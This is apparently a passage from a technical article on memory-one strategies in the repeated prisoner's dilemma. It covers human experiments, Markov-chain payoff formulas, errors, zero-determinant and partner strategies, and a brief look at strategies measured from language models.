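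| Closest simple strategy | Share of players | (p0, pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) | Partner effect | Own-move effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | (0.07, 0.18, 0.16, 0.09, 0.02) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | (0.85, 0.98, 0.29, 0.75, 0.06) | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GRIM | 21% | (0.74, 0.96, 0.26, 0.16, 0.07) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat, but opening with defection | 20% | (0.22, 0.95, 0.39, 0.52, 0.07) | 0.51 | 0.38 |
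| Always cooperate | 5% | (0.80, 0.94, 0.61, 0.56, 0.61) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| All players pooled | 100% | (0.44, 0.96, 0.31, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The pooled figures are close to semi-grim, but the partner effect and the own-move effect are at least slightly further apart in every group than in the pooled figures. Among the tit-for-tat players, the partner effect is three times the own-move effect.

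Heller and Tubul attribute the pooled result to the different mix of players in DC and CD rounds. The defectors account for a third of DC rounds but 9% of CD rounds, while the tit-for-tat players account for 16% of DC rounds and 38% of CD rounds. If every player counted equally, the group averages would give about 38% cooperation after DC and 28% after CD.

The mix of types also depends on the game. When conditions favoured cooperation most, about 85% of players were in the three groups that usually open with cooperation. When they favoured it least, about 90% were in the two groups that usually open with defection.

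### Breitmoser's reply to the averaging problem

Breitmoser had anticipated the problem, and in his main figures he calculated each person's rates before averaging over people, so that someone with many CD rounds didn't count for more. This only partly helps, because a constant defector contributes a DC rate but no CD rate.

He therefore also estimated what share of players in each treatment followed each of six kinds of strategy. The six included versions of tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, and a type that cooperates after CD but not after DC. A mixture of these could have produced the semi-grim average even if no player was semi-grim. He estimated that semi-grim players made up the majority in 15 of the 18 treatments and at least 80% in 12 of them. The estimated share of tit-for-tat players never exceeded 16%, and that of win-stay lose-shift players was zero in every treatment.

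Breitmoser's tit-for-tat type always defects after CD, apart from occasional slips, but the tit-for-tat players that Heller and Tubul found cooperate after 29% of their CD rounds. Breitmoser's method would probably have classified many of these players as semi-grim, because that was the only type on his list with moderate cooperation after both CD and DC and almost none after DD.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, answer much of this objection. They reanalysed the same 12 experiments, starting with constant defectors and three types whose five probabilities could take any value, and simplified the model step by step until the data ruled out any further simplification. They ended with three types: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both kinds of cooperator play semi-grim after the first round, but strong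 cooperators are more likely to cooperate in the first round. This mixture fitted better than every mixture they tried of deterministic strategies with errors, even when they picked the best of those for each treatment.

They also doubt that clustering finds real types. They simulated 100 people each tossing a fair coin four times, then clustered the people by their share of heads. Every simulation produced at least three groups, including one whose coins seemed to land heads about 15% of the time and another whose coins seemed to do so about 85% of the time. Four tosses per person were too few to show that the coins were all the same.

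This criticism applies to the tit-for-tat group, which has about 430 people and 1,814 DC rounds, or roughly four per person. With so few rounds, someone who cooperates after half of their DC rounds in the long run could land in this group by luck. Almost a third of the 1,734 players also never experienced all four outcomes. Heller and Tubul filled in the missing rates with the player's overall rate of cooperation, which can make a player look less responsive than they are.

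Heller and Tubul compared how well the competing descriptions fit. On their scale, 0% is the fit of a coin toss and 100% is the fit from giving each player their own observed rates. Five deterministic strategies with random errors reach 77.8%, the three semi-grim types from Backhaus and Breitmoser reach 83%, and the five clusters reach 85.3%. But the five clusters use 25 numbers, while the three types use nine. With only three clusters, the fit drops to 79%, below that of the three types. The comparison therefore favours types that respond with intermediate probabilities over strict tit-for-tat and GRIM, but it doesn't settle whether the middle rates differ between people.

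A better test would sort people by their play in half of their games and then compare how often they cooperate after CD and after DC in the other half. If the tit-for-tat group is real, its members should still cooperate much more after DC than after CD. If the group arose by chance, most of that gap should disappear.

### Asking people for their strategy

Another way to avoid the averaging problem is to have people state their strategy. According to Heller and Tubul, the economists Romero and Rosokha did this in a 2023 study with 124 players in its main treatment. Participants first chose each move themselves. They then specified a strategy by giving their probability of cooperating in each of the five situations. The computer initially only recommended the strategy's move, and participants could override it or revise the strategy. In the last phase, the computer played the strategy for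 them.

The chance of another round was 95%, so the games were long, but defecting was unusually tempting. Against a cooperator, a player who defected instead of cooperating gained 2.57 times the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain equals that difference.

Heller and Tubul matched the stated strategies to their own groups. About 39% of the players chose something like tit-for-tat, 19% something like GRIM, and 17% something like tit-for-tat with an opening defection. Another 12% nearly always defected, and the remaining 13% chose fairly random strategies that are hard to interpret. These shares are close to what Heller and Tubul expected for such a game from ordinary play, except that there was no group of constant cooperators.

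The coin-toss objection doesn't apply to the individual answers, because nobody had to infer these strategies from a handful of rounds. The answers support the view that many people respond more to their partner's move than to their own, but they don't show that people are deterministic. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that, in earlier work by Romero and Rosokha, most participants chose to randomise when they could, although their strategies became less random over time.

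Backhaus and Breitmoser object that writing a strategy is a different task from playing. One written strategy decides hundreds of moves against many partners, which spreads the risk and changes the best choice. People may also prefer a simple rule because its results are easier to work out. Someone who writes down tit-for-tat may therefore still cooperate about a third of the time after a partner defects on them in a real game.

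## Calculating what two strategies do to each other

If you know each player's five probabilities, you can calculate how their game will go on average. Each player looks only at the last round, so its outcome determines how likely each outcome of the next round is. This makes the game a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Here the states are the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. Press and Dyson (2012) point out in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that you don't need to simulate the game move by move.

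### From one round to the next

Let p be player 1's probabilities and q be player 2's. The chain's states must all be written from one player's point of view, so they list player 1's move first. The labels on p and q still list each player's own move first.

Suppose the last round was CD, so player 1 cooperated and player 2 defected. Player 1 now cooperates with probability pCD. For player 2 the same round was DC, so player 2 cooperates with probability qDC. They choose independently, so the chance that both cooperate is pCD × qDC, and the chance that only player 1 does is pCD × (1 − qDC). Working out all four outcomes this way after each possible last round gives the transition matrix M, which Baek and colleagues write in the same order:

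| Last round | Next round CC | Next round CD | Next round DC | Next round DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | pCC qCC | pCC (1 − qCC) | (1 − pCC) qCC | (1 − pCC)(1 − qCC) |
| **CD** | pCD qDC | pCD (1 − qDC) | (1 − pCD) qDC | (1 − pCD)(1 − qDC) |
| **DC** | pDC qCD | pDC (1 − qCD) | (1 − pDC) qCD | (1 − pDC)(1 − qCD) |
| **DD** | pDD qDD | pDD (1 − qDD) | (1 − pDD) qDD | (1 − pDD)(1 − qDD) |

Each row adds up to 1. The labels on p and q match in the first and last rows and differ in the two middle ones. Two tit-for-tat players are a good test of whether a program has the labels right. After CD, player 1 should defect and player 2 should cooperate, which gives DC. A program that wrongly uses qCD in that row will make both defect.

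For a numerical example, take two players who both have the average responses that Breitmoser found in laboratory experiments, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1):

| Last round | Next round CC | Next round CD | Next round DC | Next round DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **CD** | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| **DC** | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| **DD** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

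If both open with cooperation, they both cooperate again in round two with a probability of 81%. For round three, you multiply the chance of each outcome in round two by the chance that CC follows it, and add up the results:

0.81 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.67

Matrix multiplication does this for all four outcomes at once. If v1 is the list of probabilities for round one, the list for round two is v1M, the list for round three is v1M², and so on. The opening probabilities give v1:

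v1 = (p0q0, p0(1 − q0), (1 − p0)q0, (1 − p0)(1 − q0))

Pal and colleagues print this list with its two middle entries in the wrong order for their matrix. The error doesn't matter when both players are equally likely to cooperate in the first round. But when tit-for-tat plays against a player who always defects, the calculation wrongly has the defector cooperate in the first round and tit-for-tat defect. With a stopping probability of 0.01, this raises tit-for-tat's calculated average payoff from 0.99 to 1.03 points a round.

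### Averaging over the whole game

A game with stopping probability w gets as far as round t with probability (1 − w)^(t − 1), and lasts 1/w rounds on average. To find the expected share of rounds that end in each outcome, add up the lists for all the rounds, weighted by the chance of getting that far, and divide by 1/w:

v = w [v1 + (1 − w) v1M + (1 − w)² v1M² + …]

This is a geometric series, and its sum is

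v = w · v1 · (I − (1 − w)M)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which plays the part of division. The entries of v are the four shares, vCC, vCD, vDC and vDD.

The formula is easier to understand in another form:

v = w v1 + (1 − w) vM

If we pool the rounds of a very large number of games, a share w of them are first rounds, with outcomes distributed as in v1. Each remaining round follows another round in the pool. The game is equally likely to stop after any outcome, so these preceding rounds are a representative sample of the pool. Their outcomes are therefore distributed as in v, and the outcomes that follow them are distributed as in vM.

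Here is how often the two average players cooperate in games of different lengths:

| Stopping probability | Expected rounds | Both open with cooperation | Both open with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 55% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 30% | 25% |
| Close to 0 | Very many | 26% | 26% |

The opening matters a lot in a ten-round game and very little in a hundred-round one.

### Payoffs and cooperation rates

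Player 1 cooperates in CC and CD rounds, so player 1's cooperation rate is vCC + vCD, and player 2's is vCC + vDC. The average payoffs per round are

player 1: R vCC + S vCD + T vDC + P vDD

player 2: R vCC + T vCD + S vDC + P vDD

With the usual payoffs, player 1 earns an average of 3vCC + 5vDC + vDD points a round. Multiplying this by 1/w gives player 1's expected total for the game. In a very long game, the two average players end 14% of rounds in CC, 12% each in CD and DC, and 62% in DD, and each earns about 1.64 points a round.

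In the donation game, the two players' cooperation rates determine their payoffs, because each player earns the benefit times the other's rate minus the cost times their own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rates aren't enough. Two players who take turns exploiting each other cooperate half the time and average 2.5 points a round. Two players who split the game evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection also cooperate half the time, but average only 2.

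### Very long games and the first move

As w approaches 0, the first round's share of the game also approaches 0, and the second form of the equation becomes v = vM. A list of shares that satisfies this equation is called a stationary distribution because applying M leaves it unchanged.

Sometimes several lists satisfy v = vM, and then the first move can decide which one applies. Without mistakes, two tit-for-tat players who start in CC or DD stay there, and a pair that starts in CD or DC switches between those two forever. Pal and colleagues give the example of one tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation 40% of the time and another who does so 60% of the time. They end up in permanent cooperation with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, in permanent defection with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and in alternation with probability 0.52. Each player's expected payoff is therefore

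0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.52 × 2.5 = 2.26

The opening can affect the long-run average only if the four outcomes contain two or more separate groups that play can enter but never leave. Execution errors rule this out, because if each move has some chance of going wrong, every entry of M is positive and any outcome can follow any other. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* cites the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which guarantees that such a matrix has exactly one stationary distribution. The same holds without errors if all the response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

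Researchers deal with the ambiguous cases in two ways. Pal and colleagues assume no errors and weight each permanent pattern by the chance of ending up in it. Glynatsi and colleagues, like many others, assume very rare errors and ignore the opening. The choice can change the result substantially. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation each get a payoff of 3 under the first method and 2.25 under the second. A payoff for an "infinitely repeated" game is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which assumption was used.

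### Playing against someone who always defects

Against a player who always defects, the only possible outcomes are CD and DD, which makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Let x be the share of rounds in which the other player cooperates. In a very long game, that player cooperates with probability pCD after a share x of rounds and with probability pDD after the rest, so

x = x pCD + (1 − x) pDD

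and therefore

x = pDD / (1 − pCD + pDD)

The defector earns 5 points in a share x of rounds and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1 + 4x. The other player earns 0 when the defector earns 5, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − x.

Generous tit-for-tat with a generosity of 1/3 has pCD = pDD = 1/3, so x = 1/3. The defector earns about 2.33 points a round and the generous player 0.67.

| Strategy | Share of rounds it cooperates | Its own payoff | The defector's payoff |
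|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 50% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Forgiver | 50% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 33% | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Breitmoser's average player | 12.5% | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| GRIM | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Against a player who always defects, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver both cooperate every second round, because they defect after being exploited and cooperate after mutual defection. The defector averages 3 points per round, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation, so these payoffs are borderline for whether win-stay lose-shift can keep cooperation stable. A high pDD can therefore lower a player's payoff as much as a high pCD, even though only pCD directly measures the response to being exploited.

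For Repeat, pCD is 1 and pDD is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. This is another case where the opening decides everything.

In a game of limited length, the opening counts as well:

x = [w p0 + (1 − w) pDD] / [1 − (1 − w)(pCD − pDD)]

For tit-for-tat with w = 0.01, x is 0.01, or one round in an average game of 100.

### What one mistake does

If players make execution errors at rate e, M is built from the error-adjusted probabilities, (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). Before applying this to tit-for-tat, we can trace the effect of a single mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and player 1 defects by accident in round two.

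| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Player 2 | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round three, player 2 copies the defection while player 1 copies player 2's cooperation. In round four, they swap roles. They keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake.

The second mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. During the alternation, one player always means to cooperate and the other to defect. If the one who means to defect slips, both cooperate and the pair return to mutual cooperation. If the other one slips, both defect, and then they keep defecting until yet another mistake starts the alternation again. In the long run the pair spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. They cooperate 50% of the time, and each earns

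(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the same result, (R + S + T + P)/4. This value doesn't depend on how common the errors are, because rarer errors only make each phase last longer.

This matters less in shorter games. With an error rate of 1%, two tit-for-tat players who intend to cooperate in the first round still cooperate about 75% of the time in round 34. If the game lasts 100 rounds on average, they cooperate in 66% of rounds overall.

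Two win-stay lose-shift players are back to cooperation two rounds after the same mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | D (mistake) | D | C | C |
| Player 2 | C | C | D | C | C |

According to Imhof and colleagues' formula, each player earns about 3 − 5e points a round, where e is the error rate, or 2.95 points at an error rate of 1%. The formula ignores the tiny chance of two errors close together.

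The table below gives the results for very long games between two copies of the same strategy when 1% of moves go wrong. Without errors, all five strategies would cooperate and earn 3 points in every round.

| Strategy | Cooperation rate | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 |
| Forgiver | 75% | 2.74 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 |
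| GRIM | 1.5% | 1.04 |

Imhof and colleagues describe generous tit-for-tat as correcting mistakes less efficiently than win-stay lose-shift. It is slower. When q is 1/3, it loses an average of three rounds of mutual cooperation per mistake, while win-stay lose-shift loses two. But it scores slightly higher here, because only one player defects in most of those rounds, and a CD or DC round is worth an average of 2.5 points per player, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

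Forgiver does worse than its name suggests. A player who has just been exploited defects, and one who has just exploited the other cooperates, so after a mistake two Forgivers start to alternate just as two tit-for-tat players do. They do better than tit-for-tat because the next mistake ends the alternation whether it leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. After mutual defection, both cooperate in the following round.

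*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) reports a similar effect of errors on whole populations. In its model, players on a network tend to copy successful neighbours, and cooperation becomes the more common move if its benefit is large enough relative to its cost. When players use only deterministic reactive strategies and never make mistakes, endless repetition lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio needed, compared with single-round games. Any error rate above zero removes this advantage. With deterministic memory-one strategies, the advantage remains as long as errors are rare. The loss under reactive strategies fits the calculation for two tit-for-tat players, who fall to 50% cooperation however small the error rate is.

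The quick recovery of win-stay lose-shift also depends on both players moving at the same time. Imhof and colleagues note that it doesn't correct errors when players take turns, the version of the game studied in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose player 1 defects by mistake. Player 2 has just been exploited, so player 2 defects. Player 1 responds to mutual defection by cooperating, but player 2 has just gained from defecting and defects again. From then on, each player cooperates on only one of every three turns. Forgiver recovers in this version because player 2 responds to player 1's return to cooperation by cooperating too.

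### Predicting games that nobody has played

With these formulas, a researcher who has measured a player's five probabilities can predict how that player will do against opponents it has never met. Pal and colleagues found that Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 calls after being exploited and in 28 of 50 after mutual defection. Putting 0.26 and 0.56 into the formula for an opponent who always defects gives

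x = 0.56 / (1 − 0.26 + 0.56) ≈ 0.43

So Llama should cooperate in about 43% of rounds against a constant defector, who would earn about 2.7 points a round.

Pal and colleagues used such calculations to run tournaments between the measured strategies of their five models without having the models play. They also compared the strategies with a million randomly drawn memory-one opponents, which would have been far too expensive with real requests. Claude, whose strategy in the first experiment was Forgiver, came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments that included games between copies of the same strategy. The calculations assume that no move goes wrong, so Claude's results might be worse in a tournament with errors.

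The method also works for players who remember more than one round, but the matrix grows. For strategies that use the last two rounds, Pal and colleagues need 16 states, one for each pair of consecutive outcomes. A memory-one opponent can replace one with a longer memory, but Press and Dyson note that finding the right replacement requires playing or simulating the game long enough to see which histories occur.

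All these predictions require the player to be memory-one. Pal and colleagues measured the five probabilities with prompts that mentioned only the last round, but they gave each model the full history in the ten-round games. A model might respond differently to a single defection after nine rounds of cooperation than to the same defection with no earlier history.

The measured probabilities roughly predict the full cooperation in the games without an announced last round, although Gemini had opened with cooperation in only 41 of 50 calls. This is a weak test, because a game in which nobody defects depends only on p0 and pCC and so leaves pCD, pDC and pDD untested.

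## Which memory-one strategies keep cooperation stable

Two players who always cooperate each earn 3 points a round at the usual payoffs. A strategy keeps that cooperation stable if no opponent, even one who remembers the whole game, can average more than 3 against it. A longer memory gives an opponent no new ways to exploit a memory-one player, which makes this condition easier to check.

### Why a longer memory doesn't help against a memory-one player

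Suppose you play tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, against someone who tosses a fair coin every round. After a CD round, you cooperate if the other player cooperated in the round before it. You cooperated in the CD round, so the two coin tosses before it can't both have been defections. In two of the three equally likely pairs that remain, the more recent toss was cooperation, so you cooperate after two thirds of CD rounds. You always cooperate after CC and DC, and never after DD.

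A memory-one player with the responses (1, 2/3, 1, 0) would produce each outcome against the coin-tosser as often as you do. You and the memory-one player would each cooperate in 75% of rounds and average 1.875 points per round.

Press and Dyson proved that in an endless game against a memory-one player, any long-memory strategy can be replaced by a memory-one strategy without changing either player's average score. After each of the four outcomes, the replacement cooperates with the same frequency as the long-memory strategy. This works because the memory-one player looks only at the last round, so it can't respond to any link between its opponent's moves and earlier rounds. So if some opponent can average more than 3 points against a memory-one strategy, a memory-one opponent can too.

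Jones and Zhang (2004) had already proved a closely related result in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*. If your opponent's moves depend only on the last n rounds, then one of your best replies also depends only on those rounds. The result also covers games with a stopping probability.

Neither result shows that memory-one strategies are best. Which memory-one strategy can replace a longer-memory one depends on the opponent, and no single memory-one strategy can replace tit-for-two-tats against everyone. A longer memory may still help a player who meets many kinds of opponent.

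The results don't show that evolution favours short memories either. Members of a population also play against others using the same strategy, and Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) points out that a long-memory strategy's payoff against itself may depend on its memory. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* simulated populations drawn from 164 strategies and found that players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player contests.

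### Strategies that tie the two payoffs together

Over a long game, a player must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as from defecting to cooperating, give or take one switch. For a memory-one player, this means

(1 − pCC) vCC + (1 − pCD) vCD = pDC vDC + pDD vDD

where the v's are the shares of rounds with each outcome, from that player's point of view. The left side is the rate of switching to defection and the right side the rate of switching back. The equation holds whatever the opponent does. The mathematician Ethan Akin builds most of *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* on it and credits the proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund.

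For tit-for-tat, the equation reduces to vCD = vDC. The players then exploit each other equally often, so tit-for-tat forces their average payoffs to be equal in a very long game.

Press and Dyson discovered that tit-for-tat belongs to a large family of strategies that enforce a fixed linear relation between your score and your opponent's. You can construct one by choosing the four responses so that the terms of the equation match a combination of the payoffs. They called these zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant, a number calculated from a matrix, to zero.

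Equalizers are zero-determinant strategies that fix the opponent's score. Press and Dyson's formulas allow any value between P and R. One equalizer is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which holds every opponent to 2 points a round at the usual payoffs. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates in 25% of rounds, so the defector averages 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 and the equalizer averages 0.75. Against a player who always cooperates, it cooperates in two thirds of rounds, so the cooperator averages 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the equalizer averages 3.67. Press and Dyson showed that a player can't fix their own score in this way.

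A strategy gives every opponent the same payoff only if its four cooperation probabilities satisfy the relation exactly. Breitmoser's average player, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), looks much like this equalizer, but against that player a constant defector earns 1.5 and a constant cooperator earns 2.25.

Extortion strategies instead guarantee their user a larger share of whatever the players earn above P, the payoff for mutual defection. With P equal to 1 point and an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's surplus over P is always three times the opponent's. Press and Dyson's example has the responses (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The opponent does best by cooperating in every round, which earns the opponent about 1.91 points and the extortioner about 3.73, while refusing to cooperate would lower both payoffs.

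Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against an opponent that made only those small changes to its strategy that raised its own score. In all ten runs, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. An opponent who realises that the extortioner might back down has a reason to hold out. The same is true in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing.

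People seem to hold out against extortion. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) describes a 2014 experiment in which volunteers played against computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game, but the generous programs earned more on average, because people became more cooperative over time only when the program was generous.

A generous strategy in this sense uses R instead of P as the baseline for both scores, and takes the larger share of any shortfall. For example, the shortfall of (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) from 3 points is always exactly twice its opponent's. Against a constant defector, it earns 0.78 points and the defector earns 1.89.

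### Partners and rivals

A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself. When two players both use it, each earns 3 points a round, and the pair is in a Nash equilibrium because neither can earn more by changing strategy alone. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent plays. Always defecting is a rival strategy, but two players who always defect earn only 1 point each per round.

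Terms vary between papers. Hilbe and colleagues call rivals "competitive" and reserve "partner" for strategies with a stronger property, which is that any opponent who gets at least R must also leave the partner with R. Their "mild partner" is a partner as defined here. Akin calls strategies with the stronger property "good" and those with the weaker one "of Nash type".

For full cooperation with a copy, a memory-one player without errors needs p0 = 1 and pCC = 1. The other three responses decide whether an opponent can gain by defecting. Since pCC is 1, the switching equation becomes

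(1 − pCD) vCD = pDC vDC + pDD vDD

Now compare the opponent's average payoff with R. The opponent gains T − R in every round that exploits the player, and loses R − S or R − P in the rounds where the player defects:

opponent's payoff − R = (T − R) vCD − (R − S) vDC − (R − P) vDD

Multiplying by 1 − pCD and using the switching equation to replace vCD gives

(1 − pCD)(opponent's payoff − R) = [(T − R) pDC − (R − S)(1 − pCD)] vDC + [(T − R) pDD − (R − P)(1 − pCD)] vDD

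The shares vDC and vDD can't be negative. So as long as pCD is below 1, the opponent can't earn more than R if neither bracket is positive. The conditions for a partner in a very long game are therefore

pCC = 1

(T − R) pDD ≤ (R − P)(1 − pCD)

(T − R) pDC ≤ (R − S)(1 − pCD)

They match Akin's theorem. Akin also shows that a player who breaks one of them is exploitable, and that two test opponents are enough to detect this. The first always defects, so DC never occurs and only the pDD bracket matters. The second has the responses (0, 1, 1, 1), so it defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. Against it, DD does not contribute and only the pDC bracket matters.

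At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two inequalities become pDD ≤ 1 − pCD and pDC ≤ 1.5 × (1 − pCD). The more often a player cooperates after being exploited, the lower the limits on how often they can cooperate after defecting. If a player opens with cooperation, has a pCC of 1 and draws the other three responses at random, the chance that the resulting strategy is a partner is 23/54, or about 43%.

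### Strategies on the boundary

Repeat satisfies both inequalities, since pCD is 1 and the other two responses are 0, but it isn't a partner. If it opens with cooperation, it keeps cooperating with a player who always defects. The derivation fails for Repeat because 1 − pCD is zero, and Akin explicitly excludes only this case.

Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver both have a pCD of 0 and a pDD of 1, so the pDD condition holds with equality at the usual payoffs. A constant defector earns 3 points a round against either of them, the same as by cooperating. They are therefore partners under the weak inequalities used here, but not under the strict ones that Hilbe and colleagues require. The difference matters because an opponent can switch to constant defection without losing anything, and that cuts win-stay lose-shift's payoff from 3 points a round to 0.5.

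### How generous a player can be

For generous tit-for-tat, pDC is 1 and both pCD and pDD equal the generosity q, so the two conditions become

q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

By default, the Axelrod library sets generosity to the smaller of these two limits (1/3 at the usual payoffs), which is the highest value a partner strategy can have.

Testing generous tit-for-tat only against constant defectors sets the limit on q too high. At q = 1/2, a constant defector averages 3 points a round, no more than it would get from mutual cooperation. The other test opponent does better by defecting after mutual cooperation, then cooperating until both players cooperate again. On average, each cycle has one round of mutual cooperation worth 3 points to the opponent, one round worth 5 in which it defects while the generous player cooperates, and half a round worth 0 in which the generous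 player retaliates. The opponent therefore earns 8 points in 2.5 rounds, or 3.2 a round.

At q = 1/3, retaliation averages two thirds of a round per cycle. The opponent earns 8 points in 8/3 rounds, an average of exactly 3 per round. The generous player averages only 2.375, so this strategy is also on the boundary.

### When the game can end

With a stopping probability above zero, the two conditions from Hilbe and colleagues, rewritten in terms of w, are

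(1 − w)[(T − R) pDD − (R − P)(1 − pCD)] + w(T − R) ≤ 0

(1 − w)[(T − R) pDC − (R − S)(1 − pCD)] + w(T − R) ≤ 0

The brackets are the same as before. The extra term, w(T − R), accounts for the possibility that the game might end before the player can retaliate. It is positive for any w above zero, so a strategy that is exactly on the boundary in an endless game is not a partner if the game can end.

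Forgiver shows how small the violation can be. A constant defector gets 5 points from it in the first round, 1 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, which averages 3 in an endless game. With w = 0.01, each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, because the game may have ended, and the average becomes

(5 + 0.99)/(1 + 0.99) ≈ 3.01

So defecting pays slightly better than cooperating, and Forgiver is no longer a partner.

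The gain is about 1 point over an average game of 100 rounds. The defector has earned exactly as much as a cooperator would have after an even number of rounds, and 2 points more after an odd number. Long games end on an odd round about half the time, so the expected gain stays about the same however long the game is.

The result also depends on the exact payoffs. If T were 4.9 instead of 5, Forgiver would be a partner in every game with an expected length of at least 20 rounds. The result is therefore a fragile basis for judging whether a language model with this measured strategy can sustain cooperation.

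The table gives the highest stopping probability at which each strategy is still a partner, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Highest w | Shortest expected game |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.33 | 3 rounds |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 0.26 | About 4 rounds |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 0 | Endless |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | Endless |
| Forgiver | 0 | Endless |
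| Always cooperate | None | None |

GRIM punishes a defection as harshly as any memory-one strategy can. Hilbe and colleagues show that if GRIM isn't a partner, no memory-one strategy is.

### Can a partner also be a rival?

A rival has to exploit its opponent at least as often as the opponent exploits it. In a game that can end, Hilbe and colleagues find that a memory-one rival needs p0 = 0, pDD = 0 and

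(1 − w)(pCD + pDC) ≤ 1

The first two conditions mean that a rival is never the first to cooperate. If it were, a constant defector could exploit it once and end with a higher payoff. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, so no memory-one strategy is both a partner and a rival when w is above zero.

Tit-for-tat and GRIM are both partners and rivals in an endless game without errors, where one lost round has no effect on the average payoff. At w = 0.01, tit-for-tat loses narrowly to a constant defector, so it is no longer a rival. It is still a partner because the defector would have earned far more by cooperating.

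### What being a partner leaves out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that players wouldn't want to carry out. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects. If the other retaliates, they start taking turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round. If the other overlooks the defection, both go back to earning 3. In a long game, the exploited player would therefore rather not retaliate, even though the fear of retaliation gave the first player a reason to cooperate.

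Jones and Zhang therefore use a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be a best reply after every possible history, including those the players' strategies would never produce. Two tit-for-tat players pass this test only if the payoffs and the chance of another round satisfy a particular equation, whereas two GRIM players pass it over a range of values.

The partner conditions also assume that nobody makes mistakes. With rare errors, two tit-for-tat players in a very long game average 2.25 points per round. If one of them switches to always cooperating, that player earns nearly 3, because the other player returns to cooperation right after a single mistake. So tit-for-tat easily meets the partner conditions but isn't an equilibrium against itself once errors are possible.

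### Which strategies evolve

In evolutionary simulations, strategies that earn more leave more copies. A partner strategy doesn't necessarily win. Akin notes that a player in classical game theory wants a high score regardless of what the opponent gets, whereas success in evolution depends on outscoring the competition. Players who always cooperate can also spread by chance among error-free tit-for-tat players, since both earn the same.

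After Nowak and Sigmund's work on generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, Baek and colleagues compared reactive and memory-one strategies in one model. Players repeat a donation game endlessly, with rare errors, a benefit of 1 and a cost c between 0 and 1. In each step, one randomly chosen player dies and another player's offspring replaces it. More successful players are more likely to reproduce. New strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once.

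Among the four deterministic reactive strategies, cooperation kept collapsing. A single tit-for-tat mutant took over a population of 100 constant defectors with a probability of 1.3%, compared with 1% by chance. But once everyone played tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators could invade because errors hurt them less, and defectors could then invade the cooperators. The population consisted entirely of constant defectors 61.9% of the time.

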